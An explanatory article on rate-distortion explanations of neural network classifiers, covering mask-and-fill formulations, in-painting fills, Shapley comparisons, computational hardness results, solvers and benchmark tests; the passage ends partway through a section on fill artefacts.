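# In-painting generative models in rate-distortion explanations of neural networks

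## Explaining a prediction by keeping part of the input

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by marking the parts of the input that the prediction depended on. A rate-distortion explanation (RDE) marks the smallest part of the input that keeps the model's output nearly constant when the rest is replaced. The replacement can be noise, a blur, a flat colour, or the output of an in-painter, a generative model that fills in the missing part of an image, sound or map with plausible content. The choice of replacement changes what the explanation means.

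Most of the work concerns neural networks that classify images. Such a classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. If it gives "goose" a high score for a photograph of a goose, we don't know which pixels the score depended on, even if the classifier is highly accurate. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, describe a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier could get every polar bear right by detecting snow and ignoring the bear, and a goose classifier could similarly be detecting ponds.

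In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) applied their method, FIDO, to a picture of a goose. It found a small region of pixels that preserved the classifier's score when an in-painter filled in the rest. When they removed the head and body from that region by hand, the score fell. For comparison, they took a region from Dabkowski and Gal's method, which covers the bird coarsely, and used a cruder fill around it. The score also fell. Since both the region and the fill differed from FIDO's, we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

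### Masks and fills

A mask $s$ is a vector with one entry per input component, here one per pixel. An entry of 1 keeps the pixel and an entry of 0 replaces it. Replacement is necessary because a classifier has no way to accept a hole. As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out, most models require all their features to make a prediction, so "removing" a feature takes more than withholding it. Something has to stand in for the missing pixels. That something is the fill $v$, and the picture that goes into the classifier is the filled input:

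$$x \odot s + v \odot (1-s)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. Suppose an image has three grey pixels, $x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6)$, with the mask $s = (1, 0, 1)$ and a grey fill $v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The filled input, which the RDE papers call an obfuscation of $x$, is $(0.9, 0.5, 0.6)$. Many methods also allow mask entries between 0 and 1, because gradient descent needs values that can change gradually. An entry of 0.3 gives a blend of 30% original pixel and 70% fill.

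Dabkowski and Gal, Chang and colleagues and the RDE papers all use this formula, with different letters and different choices of $v$. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, considered an average colour, random noise and blurring. None of these is neutral, because the score of a filled input always depends on both the kept pixels and the fill. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of painting the removed region a constant green, which may count as evidence for grass and so raise the score of labels that often occur with grass, such as "giraffe".

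### Deleting and preserving

Fong and Vedaldi posed two different questions about a mask. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. Their "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that is enough to maintain the score. Write $f_c$ for the score that the filled input gets for the label $c$, and $\|s\|_1$ for the sum of the mask's entries. The deletion game minimises

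$$\lambda \|1-s\|_1 + f_c$$

and the preservation game minimises

$$\lambda \|s\|_1 - f_c,$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets the price of each deleted pixel in the deletion game and of each kept pixel in the preservation game. Dabkowski and Gal named the two answers the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region.

The two regions can look very different, for example when an image contains the same evidence twice, because one copy is enough to preserve the score but both must be removed to destroy it. Dabkowski and Gal show this with a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region contains only part of one seal's face, with whiskers. A person would struggle to identify it, but the classifier still gives "seal" a probability of more than 90%. The smallest destroying region is far larger because it has to cover the evidence for every seal.

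There is also a practical reason to prefer preservation. Chang and colleagues ran both searches and saw more artefacts in the deletion maps, where marked patches had no evident connection with the object. They suspect that deletion is too easy. A deletion search can lower the probability of "goose" by raising that of any one of the 999 other labels, and a great many small, meaningless changes to an image do this. A preservation search has to raise one particular label, which is harder. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately, but they used preservation for the rest of their experiments.

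RDE also addresses the preservation question. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) consider a set to contain all the relevant components if the output stays approximately the same when everything outside the set changes. This is slightly stricter than Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, which rewards a high score even when the filled input scores higher for "goose" than the original photograph. RDE penalises distortion, the expected change in the output, so a rise counts as much as a fall.

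The whole image is always sufficient, so the goal is to find the smallest sufficient set, but "smallest" can mean two things. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes subset-minimal sets, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed, from cardinally minimal sets, which have the fewest features of any sufficient set. Suppose the goose's head is sufficient alone, while the wing and tail are sufficient only together. The wing and tail then form a subset-minimal set, but the head is a smaller sufficient set. A procedure that starts with the full image and tries to remove one part at a time could end at either set, depending on the order. RDE aims for the fewest possible features.

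Researchers also use different criteria for "sufficient". *Less is More* (2025) cites a definition under which a region must retain at least 90% of the model's confidence on the whole image. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) requires only that the predicted label stay the same with at least a chosen probability when the missing features take random values.

### Sets and scores

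Many attribution methods don't return a set at all. They give each feature a number, its contribution, and the numbers add up. In the formulation of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the contributions plus a base value must equal the model's output. The usual choice of numbers is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's earnings among the members. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features and $u(S)$ the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

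$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \big).$$

The formula averages the rise in the score when feature $i$ joins each possible set of other features, giving every set size equal weight.

A toy example with two classifiers shows how this differs from a sufficient set. The goose picture has two parts, the head and the body. Classifier A outputs 1 if it receives at least one part, and classifier B outputs 1 only if it receives both. Otherwise, each outputs 0.

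| | Shapley value of head, body | Smallest set that preserves the score | Smallest set whose removal destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A (either part) | 1/2, 1/2 | one part, whichever | both parts |
| Classifier B (both parts) | 1/2, 1/2 | both parts | one part, whichever |

For A, the head adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when the body is already there, which averages to 1/2. For B, it adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when the body is already there, so the average is the same. The Shapley values are identical although the classifiers work in opposite ways, but the sufficient sets differ. With ten interchangeable parts, each would get a tenth of the credit. This is one way Shapley-based methods can give all the relevant features low values, an effect that *Less is More* reports from earlier work. A 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*,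 lists sensitivity to correlated features as another known weakness.

Sets also lose information. For classifier A, a sufficient set contains the head or the body more or less by accident, and it doesn't show that the other would also have been sufficient. Nor does it rank its members. Covert and colleagues describe such sets as coarse attributions, which mark each feature only as important or not. Kolek and colleagues accept this loss of detail for images because a single pixel has no interpretable meaning, so its individual contribution is not worth knowing. That seems right for pixels, but less obviously so for a medical record with twenty named entries.

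Scores also depend on the choice of fill, however. Covert and colleagues analysed 26 explanation methods and found that each combines three separate choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise the results. An in-painter is one way to remove features, so it could be used with Shapley values as well as sufficient sets. The quantity $u(S)$ in the formula above already assumes some fill for the features outside $S$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the axioms in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem single out the Shapley value only once $u$ is fixed, and that they do not determine which $u$ to use.

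### What an in-painter supplies

A classifier learns from a collection of images that people have photographed, selected and labelled. The data distribution is the probability that this process yields each possible image. A picture of a goose on a lake has a reasonable probability, while a grid of random colours has almost none, although it is a valid input. An input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it does not. Training does not ensure that the classifier behaves sensibly on out-of-distribution inputs. Kolek and colleagues class constant, noise and blur fills as out-of-distribution.

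A conditional distribution describes how likely different images are once some of their pixels are known. If the known pixels show the goose's head and neck, most of the likely images also contain a feathered body and water or grass, and almost none show the neck joined to the roof of a car. A conditional fill is a sample from this distribution or from a model of it. An independent fill ignores the kept pixels, so the combined image can be unrealistic even when the fill comes from a real photograph, such as a patch of motorway placed around a goose's head.

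Chang and colleagues use the conditional distribution to give "the score without these pixels" an exact meaning:

$$p(c \mid x_{\text{kept}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{missing}} \sim p(x_{\text{missing}} \mid x_{\text{kept}})} \big[\, p(c \mid x_{\text{kept}}, x_{\text{missing}}) \,\big]$$

One way to remove features from an image is to fill in the missing parts in many plausible ways, run the classifier on each completion, and average the results. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only method of removing features consistent with the axioms of probability. They also note that the standard software for Shapley values draws replacements without regard to the kept features, and that other researchers see benefits in doing so.

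No training set contains thousands of photographs that agree exactly on a given goose's head, so the conditional distribution cannot be estimated by counting. A model has to generalise from similar photographs, and an in-painter $G$ does this. It takes the kept pixels, the mask and some random numbers, and returns content for the gap. Different random numbers give different completions. The formula for the filled input stays the same, except that the output of $G$ replaces $v$.

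Several kinds of generative model can fill in the missing part of the input. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that are hard to tell from real ones, while a critic learns to tell them apart. A variational autoencoder learns to compress images into short random codes and rebuild them, so that a new code yields a new image. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, and generates an image by starting from pure noise and repeating that step. The quality of the model limits how realistic the filled inputs are, as Chang and colleagues note of their own method. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) instead avoids unrealistic fills by training the network itself to output a small sufficient set with each prediction, so the method cannot explain an existing classifier.

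In-painting and RDE began separately. FIDO (2018) searches over a keep probability for each pixel and fills the dropped pixels with a GAN. Kolek and colleagues credit it as the first work to propose this kind of fill for the deletion and preservation questions. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, did not cite FIDO and approached the preservation question through rate-distortion analysis, which information theory uses to study lossy compression. They treated the kept components as a compressed description of the input and the change in the classifier's score as the reconstruction error. They filled the other components with Gaussian noise, estimating its mean and variance from the training data. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, combined the two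 approaches by keeping the distortion objective and replacing the noise with an in-painter. They applied the method to the sounds of musical instruments and to maps of radio signal strength in cities.

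## How a rate-distortion explanation is defined and computed

Let $\Phi$ be a classifier that returns one score between 0 and 1, such as the score for "goose", and let $x$ be an input with $d$ components. Choose a set $S$ of components to keep and a probability distribution from which to draw fills. The filled input $y$ agrees with $x$ on $S$ and with a random fill everywhere else. Macdonald and colleagues define the distortion of $S$ as

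$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\big)^2\Big],$$

where the average runs over the random fills. The factor ½ is a convention and doesn't affect which set wins. The square does matter, because it makes large changes count for more: a fill that moves the score by 0.8 adds as much distortion as sixteen fills that each move it by 0.2.

The rate of $S$ is the number of components in it, $|S|$. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate that holds the distortion to a tolerance $\epsilon$:

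$$R(\epsilon) = \min\{|S| : D(S) \le \epsilon\}.$$

A rate-distortion explanation is a set that attains this minimum.

### What comes from Shannon's theory

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory concerns the fewest bits that can describe a signal if the receiver tolerates a given average error. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) illustrates the connection to explaining neural networks with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice has an image that a classifier labels "monkey". Bob has the classifier but not the image, and Alice may send him only a limited number of pixels. Bob fills in the rest with random values and runs the classifier. If Alice wants him to get "monkey" too, she should send the pixels that mattered most for that label.

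Rate-distortion explanations take the trade-off between a description's length and its error from Shannon, but they measure length in components instead of bits. A pixel with 256 possible grey levels therefore counts the same as one that can only be black or white. The positions of the pixels are not counted, although Bob needs them. Telling him which 100 of the 784 pixels in a small image he is getting would take roughly 430 bits, more than half of the 800 bits that their grey values take.

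RDE also differs from Shannon's theory in that it treats a single input rather than designing one code for a whole source of signals. It measures error in the classifier's score, so Bob's picture may look nothing like a monkey as long as it gets the right score. Bob is also a poor decoder because he fills in the missing pixels without looking at the ones he received. An in-painter would be a better decoder because it uses the received pixels to fill in the rest.

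### A worked example

As an example, the classifier $\Phi = x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$ has three binary inputs and outputs 1 if $x_1$ is 1 and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. The input is $x = (1,1,1)$, so $\Phi(x) = 1$. The fills are uniform, so a fair coin flip sets each replaced component to 0 or 1.

If $S$ is empty, all three components are random. The output is 1 when $x_1$ comes up 1 (probability 1/2) and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are not both 0 (probability 3/4), so with probability 3/8. In the other 5/8 of cases the score changes by 1, and the distortion is $\frac12 \cdot \frac58 = 0.3125$. The same calculation for the other sets gives:

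| Kept set | Probability that the output stays 1 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 0.3125 |
| {1} | 3/4 | 0.125 |
| {2} or {3} | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| {2, 3} | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0 |

The rate-distortion function follows from the table. For a tolerance of 0.3125 or more, $R(\epsilon) = 0$, because even the empty set has a low enough distortion. From 0.125 up to just below 0.3125, $R(\epsilon) = 1$. In this range, {1} is the only explanation below 0.25. From 0.25, {2} and {3} also qualify, although {1} has a lower distortion. Below 0.125, $R(\epsilon) = 2$, and there are two equally good explanations, {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

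The explanation depends on the distribution of the fills as well as on the classifier. Suppose each replaced component becomes 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. Keeping $x_1$ alone then fails only when $x_2$ and $x_3$ both become 0, which has probability 0.01, so the distortion of {1} falls from 0.125 to 0.005. At a tolerance of 0.01, the explanation shrinks from two components to one, although the classifier and the input have not changed.

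Keeping more components can also increase the distortion. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cat-or-dog classifier and a picture that contains both animals. A set that covers the cat becomes less sufficient for "cat" when it is extended to include parts of the dog. The same effect occurs in a two-input classifier where $x_1$ means "cat visible", $x_2$ means "dog visible", and the output is "cat" unless there is a dog and no cat. For a picture with both, keeping neither input gives a distortion of 0.125 under uniform fills. Keeping only $x_2$ raises it to 0.25, and keeping only $x_1$ lowers it to 0. The distortion therefore may not rise steadily when a search drops components one at a time.

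### Sufficient with a given probability

For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, distortion has a simple reading. The squared difference is 1 when the filled input changes the output and 0 when it doesn't, so $D(S)$ is half the probability of a change. Call $S$ a δ-relevant set if the output stays the same with probability at least δ. Then

$$\Pr\big(\Phi(y)=\Phi(x)\big) \ge \delta \quad\text{exactly when}\quad D(S) \le \frac{1-\delta}{2}.$$

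In the worked example, {1} is 0.75-relevant and has distortion $(1-0.75)/2 = 0.125$.

Setting δ to 1 requires that no fill change the output. Logicians call a set that meets this requirement a prime implicant explanation if no component can be removed without violating it. Wäldchen and colleagues think the requirement is too strict for images. Small patches of adversarial pixels can change a classifier's prediction from almost anywhere in a picture, so a set that preserves the output under every fill has to cover most of the picture, whatever the size of the object. A δ slightly below 1 allows these rare fills to change the output. However, a slight change in δ can lead to a very different smallest set, even one that shares no component with the old one.

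### Why the exact answer is out of reach

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels and therefore $2^{784}$ possible sets $S$. Some problems with this many possibilities have algorithms that avoid trying them all, but Macdonald and colleagues proved that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist here.

They studied classifiers in the form of Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, with uniform fills. The problem is to decide whether some δ-relevant set has at most $k$ components. For any δ from ½ up to but not including 1, this problem is complete for the class NP<sup>PP</sup>, meaning it is among the hardest in that class. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of a possibly very large number of cases give a yes. In NP<sup>PP</sup>,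 even checking a proposed solution may require solving a PP problem. For RDE, the NP part is searching over sets, and the PP part is calculating how often random fills preserve the output for a given set. Wäldchen and colleagues later extended the result to every δ strictly between 0 and 1.

Sampling makes the PP part much easier in practice. Wäldchen and colleagues show this for a version of the problem with a margin γ, where the checker only has to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall short of δ − γ. Then $2\ln 3/\gamma^2$ random fills, rounded up, are enough to classify a set correctly with probability at least 2/3. For a margin of 0.1, that is 220 fills, regardless of the number of pixels. Sampling does not remove the search over sets, which is hard even to approximate.

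The second theorem concerns approximation. Keeping everything gives a set at most $d$ times larger than the smallest δ-relevant set. Macdonald and colleagues show that for any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, unless P = NP (every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable, which most computer scientists doubt). When α is close to 0, this rules out even a guarantee that is hardly better than the trivial one. According to Wäldchen and colleagues, the margin γ doesn't help with this.

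The proof starts from SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It turns the formula into a classifier whose smallest δ-relevant set is tiny if such an assignment exists and huge if it doesn't.

1. Replace each variable of the formula by the AND of $q$ new input components, and set all these components to 1 in the input $x$. Keeping a group of $q$ components makes its variable true. Randomising the group makes the variable false almost every time, since all $q$ coin flips would have to come up 1. The choice of which groups to keep thus stands in for the choice of true and false values.
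2. Add $M$ further components, also set to 1, and let the classifier output 1 if the formula is true or if all $M$ of these are 1. This guarantees that $\Phi(x) = 1$, whether or not the formula has a solution.
3. If the formula has a solution, keep the groups of its true variables. This set is δ-relevant and has at most $q$ times as many components as the formula has variables. If the formula has no solution, only the $M$ extra components can produce a 1, and a δ-relevant set has to contain nearly all of them.

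For a formula with ten variables and δ = 0.9, $q = 7$ is enough, so a formula with a solution yields a set of at most 70 components. With $M$ = 1,000,000, a formula without a solution requires all million extra components, because randomising even one of them cuts the probability of a 1 to a half. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of 10,000 of the smallest set would return at most 700,000 components in the first case and at least a million in the second. The size of its set would show whether the formula has a solution, so a fast algorithm of this kind would solve SAT.

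The problem is also hard for neural networks because they can represent Boolean circuits. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that limiting depth or weight size wouldn't rule out the hard cases, since networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can represent them. Still, these are worst-case results, and a classifier trained on photographs may have structure that makes its small sufficient sets easier to find. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had described such structure well enough to exploit it, and they conclude that heuristics with careful numerical tests are the only option for now.

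Both theorems cover only fills that set the missing components by independent coin flips. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that the hardness extends to many of the distributions used in Anchors, a related method that looks for a few feature values that nearly determine a prediction, but they prove nothing about conditional fills.

Simpler models allow exact answers. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) studies decision trees, which make predictions by testing one feature at a time. For these, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists drops from NP<sup>PP</sup> to NP, and existing logic solvers can handle it. The paper also proposes a looser criterion, which limits the probability that a random input both matches $x$ on $S$ and gets a different prediction. Adding features to $S$ never increases this probability, so for decision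 trees a polynomial-time algorithm can find a set from which no feature can be dropped.

However, the looser criterion measures something different, and a large set can meet it simply because very few random inputs match the values it fixes. In the worked example, {1} and {2, 3} both score 1/8, even though keeping {1} preserves the output with probability 3/4 and keeping {2, 3} preserves it with probability only 1/2. The scores are equal because few random inputs have both $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$.

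### The original solver

Macdonald and colleagues gave up on exact sets and let each mask entry take any value from 0 to 1. The filled input is then a blend of the original and a random fill $v$, and the sum of the mask's entries, $\|s\|_1$, replaces the number of kept components. The solver minimises

$$D(s) + \lambda \|s\|_1.$$

In the worked example, if each component is either kept whole or dropped, a λ between 0.125 and 0.1875 selects {1}. A lower λ selects two components, and a higher λ selects none. On a real image, nobody knows these thresholds in advance, so λ needs tuning.

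The relaxation also allows masks that have no counterpart in the original definition. If every entry is 0.5, the classifier receives a faded copy of the whole image mixed with faded noise, and it may well recognise the object even though no pixel is fully kept. A low distortion for such a mask doesn't show that fully keeping some small set of pixels would give a distortion as low.

The next difficulty is the average over fills. Macdonald and colleagues split the distortion into two parts:

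$$D(s) = \tfrac12\big(\Phi(x) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(y)]\big)^2 + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}[\Phi(y)].$$

The first part (the bias) measures how far the average score is from the original score, and the second (the variance) measures how much the score varies between fills. For {1} in the worked example, the average score is 3/4, so the bias contributes 1/32 and the variance 3/32, for a total of 0.125. The split is useful because the solver needs only the mean and variance of the network's output, and it can estimate both without drawing any fills.

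The method for this is assumed density filtering, which starts from the mean and covariance of the Gaussian fills. The mean of the filled input is $x \odot s + \mathbb{E}[v] \odot (1-s)$, and its covariance is that of the fill, scaled down according to the mask. For example, a pixel with mask entry 0.3 has 70% of the fill's standard deviation.

The solver passes these quantities through the network one layer at a time. Most layers multiply their input by a weight matrix $W$ and add a vector $b$. A Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ goes in, and a Gaussian with mean $W\mu + b$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$ comes out, with no approximation. Then comes the activation function, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its output is no longer Gaussian, but its mean has an exact formula. For a single value with mean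 $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \sigma f(\mu/\sigma) + \mu F(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $f$ is the standard bell curve and $F(t)$ is the area under it to the left of $t$. A similar formula gives the variance. If $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the mean after the ReLU is about 0.40 and the variance about 0.34. Simply feeding the mean through the ReLU would have given 0 and missed the effect of the noise. The solver now pretends that the result is a Gaussian with this mean and variance, and goes on to the next layer. At the last layer it has an explicit expression for the distortion, and gradient descent can adjust the mask.

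Storing correlations takes a great deal of memory. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 components, so a full covariance matrix would have more than 22 billion entries. Macdonald and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One ignores correlations within each layer and tracks only the variances. The other approximates the covariance of the input by $QQ^\top$, where $Q$ has 30 columns, and passes $Q$ through the network. At the input, $Q$ has about 4.5 million entries.

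Assumed density filtering suits a Gaussian fill because the fill's mean and covariance stay the same throughout the search, and the mask only rescales them. An in-painter's output changes with the mask, and there is no formula for its mean and covariance. Estimating them would require sampling completions, which assumed density filtering is meant to avoid.

A mean and a covariance may also summarize an in-painter's output poorly. If the in-painter surrounds a goose with water half the time and grass the other half, a Gaussian with the same mean is centred on a blend of water and grass, which appears neither in the in-painter's output nor in real photographs. One could treat the in-painter and the classifier as one network and pass the moments of the random numbers through both. But the approximation would have to stay accurate while the in-painter turns Gaussian noise into images, whose distribution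 is far from Gaussian.

### Sampling instead of formulas

The alternative is Monte Carlo estimation, which means drawing some fills, running the classifier on each filled input and averaging the distortions. Kolek and colleagues use this method in their general version of RDE. It only requires sampling the fill and computing gradients through the model, so it works for both noise and in-painters.

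It is slower, though. For their pixel explanations of ImageNet photographs, Kolek and colleagues estimated the distortion with 64 noise fills at each of 2,000 gradient steps, or 128,000 filled inputs for one explanation. (The noise had the mean and standard deviation of the image rather than of the training set.) An in-painter would add the time needed to generate each fill.

Their version also allows different measures of distortion. For a model that predicts a map of values, for example, distortion can be the squared distance between two maps. For a classifier, it can be measured on the raw scores or on the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them. Adding the same constant to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the scores for "goose" and "duck" go from 5 and 2 to 8 and 5, the classifier is exactly as confident as before, but the squared change in the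 raw score for "goose" is 9. Macdonald and colleagues computed their maps from raw scores, while Kolek and colleagues used probabilities for photographs.

The choice of components also affects the rate. Kolek and colleagues compare pixel masks with CartoonX, a form of RDE that masks wavelet coefficients, which each describe part of the image at a particular position and level of detail. A few coefficients can describe a large smooth area that would take thousands of pixels, so keeping smooth areas adds little to the rate. On a picture of a snail, the pixel mask marked the inner shell and part of the head, whereas CartoonX kept the shell without the head. Across a sample of ImageNet pictures, the wavelet masks reached lower distortion with fewer coefficients. The pixel method applied noise to pixels and CartoonX applied it to coefficients, so the choice of components may not explain all of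 the difference.

Kolek and colleagues describe two other ways to search. One learns a probability of keeping each component, so the classifier receives masks of zeros and ones rather than blends. The other is matching pursuit, a greedy method that needs no gradients. It starts with nothing kept, tries adding each component in turn, keeps the one that lowers the distortion most, and repeats until the distortion is low enough or the set reaches a chosen size. In the worked example, it would pick $x_1$ first (a distortion of 0.125 against 0.25) and then either of the others.

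A greedy search can keep more parts than necessary. Suppose a classifier outputs "goose" if it detects both a wing and a tail, or a head and at least two of four smaller cues, and a picture contains all seven parts. If each part that isn't kept has a 50% chance of appearing in the fill, the head is the best single part to keep, because it preserves the output with a probability of 77%, compared with 67% for the wing. At each later step, adding a smaller cue raises this probability more than adding the wing does. The search therefore ends with three parts, the head and two cues, although the wing and tail would have been enough.

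Matching pursuit also takes a lot of computation when there are many components. Choosing 100 of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit takes 73,450 estimates of the distortion, and each estimate needs many fills. Kolek and colleagues recommend matching pursuit for inputs with few components or for very small masks.

### Fixing the size in advance

One can also fix the size and minimise the distortion, rather than fix a tolerance and minimise the size. Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, and Kolek and colleagues both define RDE this way, as the search for the mask with the least distortion among all masks that keep at most $\ell$ components. Both then return to a penalty weight λ to make the problem computable.

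Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta instead keep the limit on size. They minimise $D(s)$ over masks with entries between 0 and 1 whose sum is at most $k$, and use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 for optimisation under constraints. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the distortion, which shows how the distortion would respond to a small increase in each mask entry.
2. Find the allowed mask $m$ that would be best if the gradient stayed constant. This is easy: set the $k$ entries with the most negative gradients to 1 and the rest to 0. If fewer than $k$ gradients are negative, set only those entries to 1.
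3. Move the current mask part of the way towards $m$.

With five components, a limit of $k = 2$ and a current mask with every entry at 0.2, a gradient of $(-0.3, 0.1, -0.5, -0.2, 0)$ gives the target mask $m = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0)$. Moving halfway to the target gives $(0.6, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1)$, whose entries add up to 1.5. The new mask always stays within the limit because a weighted average of two allowed masks is also allowed.

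The user no longer has to guess a λ, but the limit controls size only loosely, since a limit of 100 also allows 200 pixels at half strength. Frank-Wolfe's usual advantage, avoiding a slow projection back into the allowed region after each gradient step, matters little here because the paper describes a fast projection for this region. The hardness results still apply. Because the distortion is not convex, the algorithm may stop at a mask that is only locally good.

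A mask optimised for one size may be poor at another, and Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta offer two remedies. The multi-rate version solves the problem for several values of $k$ and averages the masks, so that components that appear in many solutions rank highest. The ordering version searches directly for a ranking of all components that gives low average distortion across all possible cut-offs. It needs a square matrix with a row and a column for each component, which is feasible for 784 pixels but not for 150,528 colour values. All these versions kept the original solver's assumed density filtering and Gaussian fills.

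### The tests on MNIST and STL-10

Macdonald and colleagues tested the original solver on MNIST digits and on STL-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The digit classifier was 99% accurate. For the photographs, they replaced the max-pooling layers in VGG-16, a standard image network, with average-pooling and retrained it to 93.5% accuracy. They don't give a reason for this, but averaging is a linear operation, so means and covariances pass through it without any new approximation.

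Macdonald and colleagues compared RDE with seven other methods that give each pixel a relevance score: layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition, sensitivity analysis, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, SHAP and LIME. To compare them fairly, the test uses only the order in which each method ranks the components. It starts from a completely random input and restores the original values in stages, beginning with the highest-ranked components. After each stage, it records the distortion, which is how far the classifier's score still is from the original. The distortion should fall quickly if the ranking is good. They averaged the distortion curves over 50 images from each dataset, five per class, with 512 random inputs per image for MNIST and 64 for STL-10.

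On MNIST, distortion fell fastest for RDE. On one handwritten six, both versions of the solver marked an area at the top, where a six differs from a zero or an eight. On STL-10, distortion again fell fastest for RDE when only a small part of the image had been restored, but some other methods reached lower distortion at higher rates. Macdonald and colleagues expected this because the penalty on the mask pushes most entries towards zero, so the mask identifies a few important components but contains little information about how to rank the rest.

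RDE had a built-in advantage in this comparison because the test puts random values in the unrestored components and measures the change in the score, which is very nearly the quantity that RDE minimises. None of the seven other methods optimises it. The result is still evidence that the solver works, because the relaxed mask and the layer-by-layer Gaussian approximation could both have spoiled the search and evidently didn't. It is much weaker evidence about which pixels matter in realistic images, because the classifier doesn't receive a realistic image until nearly all of the original has been restored. Macdonald and colleagues also did little tuning, choosing λ and the other parameters using one image from each dataset.

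Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta repeated the tests in 2021 with the same classifiers and number of images. On MNIST, the ordering version did best overall. On STL-10, they combined masks for 15 sizes, from 2,000 to 50,000 components. The combined masks beat the original RDE at every rate and largely corrected its weakness at high rates. Frank-Wolfe also outperformed projected gradient descent until about 40% of the components were restored, after which the two were similar. The computation was fast, at least for digits, where masks looked the same after 50 steps as after 200. Like the earlier tests, these used noise for the missing components, both to compute the masks and to score them.

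## What noise, blur and blank fills do to an explanation

An RDE search evaluates masks by the classifier's scores on filled inputs. With a noise fill, such an input might show a goose's head surrounded by static, unlike anything in the training set. Training reduces the network's errors on the training images but does not directly constrain its scores on very different inputs. A low or high distortion may therefore reflect behaviour that never occurs on a real photograph.

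As a small example, let $x_1 = 1$ if a picture contains a goose and $x_2 = 1$ if it contains water, and suppose that geese and water always appear together in the data. Only the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0) occur. At least four classifiers then agree on all the data, but they get different explanations for the input (1, 1) with coin-flip fills:

| Classifier | Smallest set with zero distortion |
|---|---|
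| $x_1$ | {1} |
| $x_2$ | {2} |
| $x_1 \wedge x_2$ | {1, 2} |
| $x_1 \vee x_2$ | {1} or {2} |

The explanations differ only because the formulas give different outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that never occur. Each explanation is correct about its own formula, and anyone planning to use the classifier on dry land would want to know which one it follows. But the training data gives no reason to prefer one formula over another. Kolek and colleagues describe such inputs as lying in undeveloped regions of the model, and argue that they can corrupt an explanation of how the model treats realistic data.

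How much this matters depends on how real classifiers react to filled inputs.

### Leftover evidence and missingness bias

A fill can leave information about the object it covers. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) took 1,000 photographs of birds, located each bird with a segmentation model and filled its area in four ways. A classifier correctly classified 92.3% of the original photographs. It still classified 26.4% correctly after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after in-painting and 4.4% after adding noise. Some of these correct answers may come from the background, but that was the same in all four versions. The bird's outline also remained visible under blur, grey and noise.

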